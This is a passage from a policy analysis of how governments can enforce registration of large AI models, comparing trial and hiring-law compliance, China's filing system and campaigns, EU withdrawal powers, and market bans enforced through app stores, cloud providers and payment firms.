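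Large AI developers differ from the typical trial sponsor, however. Many of the sponsors were universities, where a researcher may have moved to another job before the results were due. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside government, and about 12 times as high for sponsors that ran many trials as for those that ran few. A large AI company has lawyers who track deadlines, and New York's statement takes much less work than a set of trial results. Most of the companies that New York expects to register therefore probably will.

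### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

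In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use a tool that requires one, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the requirement. They called this situation "null compliance".

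New York City did little to detect violations of Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. It relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years, perhaps because job applicants rarely know that software has assessed them. City officials also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies (*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025).

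New York State's AI registry avoids much of this problem because it covers a few conspicuous companies and uses numerical thresholds. The hiring law is a closer parallel to the EU's difficulties with internal and modified models, where a developer decides for itself whether an unreleased model is still a research project, or whether its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original compute. If the developer decides that it has no duty to notify, a regulator can't tell from its silence whether that decision was right.

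| | ClinicalTrials.gov | Local Law 144 | New York State's AI registry | EU notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Thousands of trial sponsors | Employers that use certain hiring tools | A few large developers | Providers of the most capable models |
| Can outsiders see an omission? | Yes, for registered trials | Rarely | Usually, if the developer is well known | Rarely, for internal and modified models |
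| Penalty | Over $10,000 a day | Up to $1,500 per violation | $1,000 a day, possibly more | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Regulators could reduce this ambiguity by requiring every company that controls a large cluster of AI chips to file a yearly statement. A company that believes it has no model to register would say so and give its reasons in a sentence or two. Officials could then check those reasons, and a developer with a hidden model would have to sign a false statement instead of staying silent.

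## Keeping unregistered models off the market

When fines are too small to deter a developer, a government could reduce the developer's earnings by forbidding other companies to host, sell or use unregistered models. It would enforce this ban mainly against app stores, cloud companies and business customers, which are usually easier to find and punish than a developer abroad.

### Putting bans ahead of fines

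The ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 would apply to companies, individuals and government bodies that buy a model's services. Customers could ask the developer for proof of registration.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by keeping unregistered models off the market, with fines second. They argue that a public agency can catch only as many offenders as its staff have time to investigate, and give the US tax service as an example. If customers have to check registrations, the agency needs fewer investigators. Other laws already require private parties to check on each other, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. American pharmacies must confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug, and employers using the US E-Verify system check that new staff are allowed to work in the country.

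Under the scheme proposed by McKernon and colleagues, anyone could search a public list that gave each registered model a unique number, while most of the entry stayed confidential. Developers would also receive a digital certificate, like those browsers use to check websites. Customers that used unregistered models would face fines based on their size and how much they used the models, perhaps starting 6 to 12 months after the registry opened. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting members of the public. They want makers of phones, search engines and software to demand a guarantee of registration in their contracts.

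A ban changes the earlier condition for deterrence, because the developer keeps only part of its gain:

p × F > (1 − s) × G

Here p is the chance of a penalty, F the fine, G the gain from hiding the model and s the share of that gain that the ban prevents. In the earlier example, the gain was €200 million and the maximum fine €60 million. If the ban prevented 80% of the gain, €40 million would remain, and a 67% chance of the maximum fine would be enough. If the chance were only 20%, the ban would have to prevent 94% of the gain.

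The main practical difficulty is that customers may use models too small to need registration, but can't tell whether an unlisted model is exempt or undeclared. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee that their models are either registered or demonstrably exempt, but customers can't check a claim about training compute. The regulator could help by requiring developers to file a short statement for models near the threshold and giving them a receipt to show customers. If a statement proved false, the developer would be liable to the regulator and to everyone who had relied on it.

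### How China's filing system works

China operates the largest system of this kind. It largely avoids the problem of exempt models because the duty to file depends on whether a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people, not on how much compute was used to train its model. The law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that the official definition of a provider includes companies that supply generative AI through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

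Services built on someone else's model usually follow a simpler procedure, called registration. 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, an analysis from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, explain how the rules apply to different companies:

| What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Trains its own model and offers it to the public | Filing with the national regulator |
| Runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public | Usually filing with the national regulator |
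| Builds an app that directly calls a filed model | Registration with the local regulator |
| Adds instructions or a document library to a filed model | Usually registration only |
| Retrains a filed model so much that it becomes a separate model under the company's control | Probably a new filing |
| Gives a closed AI tool only to its own staff | Neither |

China has no numerical limit for fine-tuning like the EU's one-third guideline. According to 朱 and 吕, a company deciding whether a fine-tuned model needs a new filing has to consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially and who controls the result. This is less certain than the EU's figure, but a company can't avoid a new filing simply by keeping its added compute below a known limit.

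A company files a model through its provincial cyberspace office, which passes the filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, as the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains. Many of the same companies must also make a separate algorithm filing. In Beijing, companies had filed 216 models by February 2026, and officials had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

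The company has to describe the model's origin, training data and safeguards, and show that the service is safe. In 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services. *人工智能月刊* (2025), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists them among that June's developments. The committee's earlier version, from February 2024, shows the kind of testing involved. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions in a test set, and no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer. These tests are mostly about content, so they apply to a small chatbot but not to a huge model used only in a laboratory.

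Anyone can check whether a service has a filing. An app already on the market must show the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website where companies can submit filings and the public can look them up, as announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

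The lists have grown quickly. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for April from 朱 and 吕, and those for October from the Cyberspace Administration of China:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
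| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In May 2026, Epoch AI counted only about 18 models worldwide above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A Western registry of such models would be far shorter than China's and easier for customers to search. China's registry is better suited to finding unfiled public services, but it would not reveal an unreported training run.

### Action against unfiled services

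Chinese officials have acted against unfiled services since the rules began. In August 2023, about two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese app store. Press reports from 2024 describe officials in Chongqing ordering local companies to stop offering ChatGPT or similar services through websites that had not passed a security assessment. Such a reseller needs only a website and an account with a foreign developer, and officials in Chongqing can close the website even though they can't easily punish a developer like OpenAI.

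朱 and 吕 describe a local inspection of a company that had added a filed model to its own product through an API. The company assumed the model's filing covered its product too. Officials disagreed and made the company go through the proper procedure. 朱 and 吕 don't name the company or mention a fine.

The first national campaign to target unfiled services began in April 2025. Its first phase covered companies that offered generative AI to the public without filing or registering, as well as people who cloned voices without consent, sold face-swapping tools or failed to label AI content (China Daily (2025)). By 20 June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products (Jiang (2025), *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*), removed 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products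 since April* (2025) describes the products only as "non-compliant", so some may have been unfiled, while others may have been filed but broken the rules on deepfakes or labelling.

A larger campaign began in April 2026 and again named failure to file as a target. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and removed nine open datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The product total is about ten times the number of services and apps on the two official lists at the end of April. Either many products were missing from the lists or officials also counted many other violations, but the published total doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't show how many products closed, filed and continued, or reappeared under another name.

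The second phase concentrated on content, and officials dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. In its September report on the results, Xinhua said officials could warn or fine providers that refused to correct violations, or remove or close their AI products, but it didn't give the size of the fines. For a company that depends on Chinese users, an order to remove or close its service probably matters more than a fine.

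Filings increased during the campaign. The national list grew by about 30 services a month from January to April 2026 and by about 63 a month from May to October. Over the same periods, local registrations rose from about 24 a month to 71. The campaign may have persuaded companies to file, but it may not account for the whole increase. Companies were also launching more AI products, and some filings completed in May or June must have begun before the campaign, since a filing takes about two months even in Beijing.

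### What an app store can check

Before publishing an app, a store can look up the app's filing number and check that the entry matches the company and model the app names. Xinhua reported that Huawei's store added a special check of generative AI filings and labels during the 2026 campaign. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of the apps already in their stores, though Xinhua does not say whether they recheck the model as well as the content.

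A store can't normally see which model an app uses, because the app sends each question to the developer's server. A developer could file one model, obtain a number and later connect the app to another. The certificates proposed by McKernon and colleagues have the same weakness, since a valid certificate proves that a model is registered but not that it produced a particular answer. If the filed model's developer cooperated, a store could use the ancestry tests described earlier to compare the app's answers with that model's. The store would still have no control over people who used the service through a web browser.

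### Cloud companies

Some cloud companies offer a catalogue of ready-made models. They know which models they supply, so they could require a registration number for each and remove any that lost its registration. A single check on each model would cover many business customers.

A company that only rents out chips knows much less, because its customers load their own weights. It could require customers with large clusters to name the model they intend to run. If the registry recorded a hash of each model's weights, the company could also run a program that hashed the customer's file and compared the two hashes. This would confirm honest declarations, but even a slightly modified copy would not match. Customers might also object to any program that read their weights, even if it reported only the hash.

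### Sites that host weights

A model-hosting site can examine more than any other point of enforcement because it has the weights. It can count them, compare them with those of known models and see who uploaded them. It can't measure the training compute directly, but it can use the 6ND formula (compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens) to decide which uploads need a closer look. A dense model reaches 10^25 FLOP with about 42 billion weights if it was trained on 40 trillion tokens, or about 83 billion if it was trained on 20 trillion.

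A site could therefore require a registration number or a statement of exemption for every upload above 40 billion weights, which would affect very few hobbyists. The threshold would also cover many sparse models that are exempt, but their developers would only have to explain why they are exempt. It would miss a smaller model trained on an unusually large amount of data.

The check would have to happen before publication, because a site can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

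### Payment firms

Payment firms know who receives money for a service and can stop the payments. They usually can't tell which model the customer used, so the regulator would have to give them a list of companies whose models were banned. A 2006 US law similarly requires payment firms to have procedures to block payments to illegal gambling websites, many of which are abroad.

Blocking payments could give a regulator some power over a foreign developer that sells subscriptions but has no office or assets in the country. It would do nothing about free models. Blocking every payment to a large company because one of its models was unregistered would also harm customers of its other products, so a regulator would probably reserve this measure for developers that ignored repeated orders.

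### Public purchasers

A government can refuse to buy unregistered models without waiting for a law that binds private customers. It can put the model's registration number in the contract, require the supplier to report any change of model and reserve the right to inspect the supplier's records. Inspections would let officials check more than registration, including training compute. A developer that wanted government contracts would have to accept these terms.

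In October 2025, the CAC and China's planning agency issued guidelines on government use of AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). CSET notes that the guidelines don't specify how agencies should choose models. They do urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as higher levels, which would leave fewer models to check.

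### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a model already on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission may be able to use its withdrawal power against an undeclared model, because that power, unlike the power to order compliance, isn't tied to particular duties. But a withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate", and a missing notice alone would probably not justify one, because the provider could file the notice in a day. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider refused to answer questions or if an evaluation showed that the model was dangerous.

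Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's request to withdraw a model goes to the provider, which can be fined for ignoring it. A developer with no assets in Europe could ignore both the request and the fine. The article does not let the Commission order an app store, cloud company or customer to stop supplying or using the model. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have had any model withdrawn.

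The EU could close part of this gap by adapting a rule it already has for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act will require importers and distributors to check, before selling such a system, that its provider has completed the required assessment. If a similar rule covered general-purpose models, a company would have to obtain proof of notification before selling one in Europe. Providers already have to give technical information to companies that build on their models, so they could include the proof with that information.

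### Weights that people have already downloaded

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer loses its registration, even if every hosting site deletes the model. An EU recall would have the same problem, because the provider cannot disable downloaded copies.

China's rules partly address the problem of unregistered open-weight models because they also make the company that runs a model responsible for it. A company that puts an unfiled open-weight model on its own server and opens it to the public has to file, even if someone else trained the model. Officials can find that company through its website or app. This approach doesn't work for a person running the model at home.

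McKernon and colleagues would accept that gap to control the business market, where most of the money is. A bank or software company has auditors and contracts to consider, and would be unlikely to keep using a banned model when lawful ones were available. The ban would not deter criminals, who are the users a government would worry about most if the model could help with cyber-attacks. For a dangerous open-weight model, a check before publication is therefore much more useful than a ban afterwards.

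### Models that never reach a customer

A developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't need an app store, a hosting site or a payment firm, so checks by those companies wouldn't catch an unregistered one. China exempts this internal use altogether. Hadfield and colleagues' proposed ban on deploying or using an unregistered model could be read to cover it, but there would be no customer to ask for the registration number.

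A developer that keeps an unregistered model internal can still profit from it. It can use the model to write software, for example, or to generate training data for a smaller model that it registers and sells. Customers would find the smaller model on the register and have no reason to suspect that the larger one existed. A strict ban on selling unregistered models could even encourage a developer to keep its strongest model internal.

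If the developer rents its chips, cloud companies could help by asking what each large cluster is running. If it owns the data centre, market bans do little, and officials would have to rely on the methods described in earlier sections, especially inspections, power measurements and reports from insiders.

### When filing becomes censorship

A government that can keep unregistered models off the market can also refuse to register models whose answers it dislikes. China's standards committee put content that violates "core socialist values" first in its 2024 list of risks, and a company can't lawfully offer a covered service to the public until it completes its filing. In April 2026, the regulator announced one campaign both to check models for "registration compliance" and to act against AI content that distorts classic literature (Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI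 content production* (2026)). By September, officials were reporting action against accounts that had used AI to rewrite the classic novels *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*.

Supporters of a registry can reply that their proposals contain no such test. Hadfield and colleagues would require only disclosure, and McKernon and colleagues reject licensing requirements and mandatory standards. An official who received a complete and truthful form would have to register the model, whatever its political views. This is a good answer to the claim that registration is itself censorship, but it also means that the registry could not keep a dangerous model off the market if its developer had described it honestly. A government would need a separate law for that, with its own tests and safeguards.

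The reply is weaker about what a later government might do. Once app stores and cloud companies can block every model missing from a list, officials could block more models just by changing the conditions for being on it. Legislators could make this harder by writing the permitted reasons for refusal into the law, requiring officials to publish each refusal and giving developers a quick appeal to a court. The court would only have to decide whether the form was incomplete or false.
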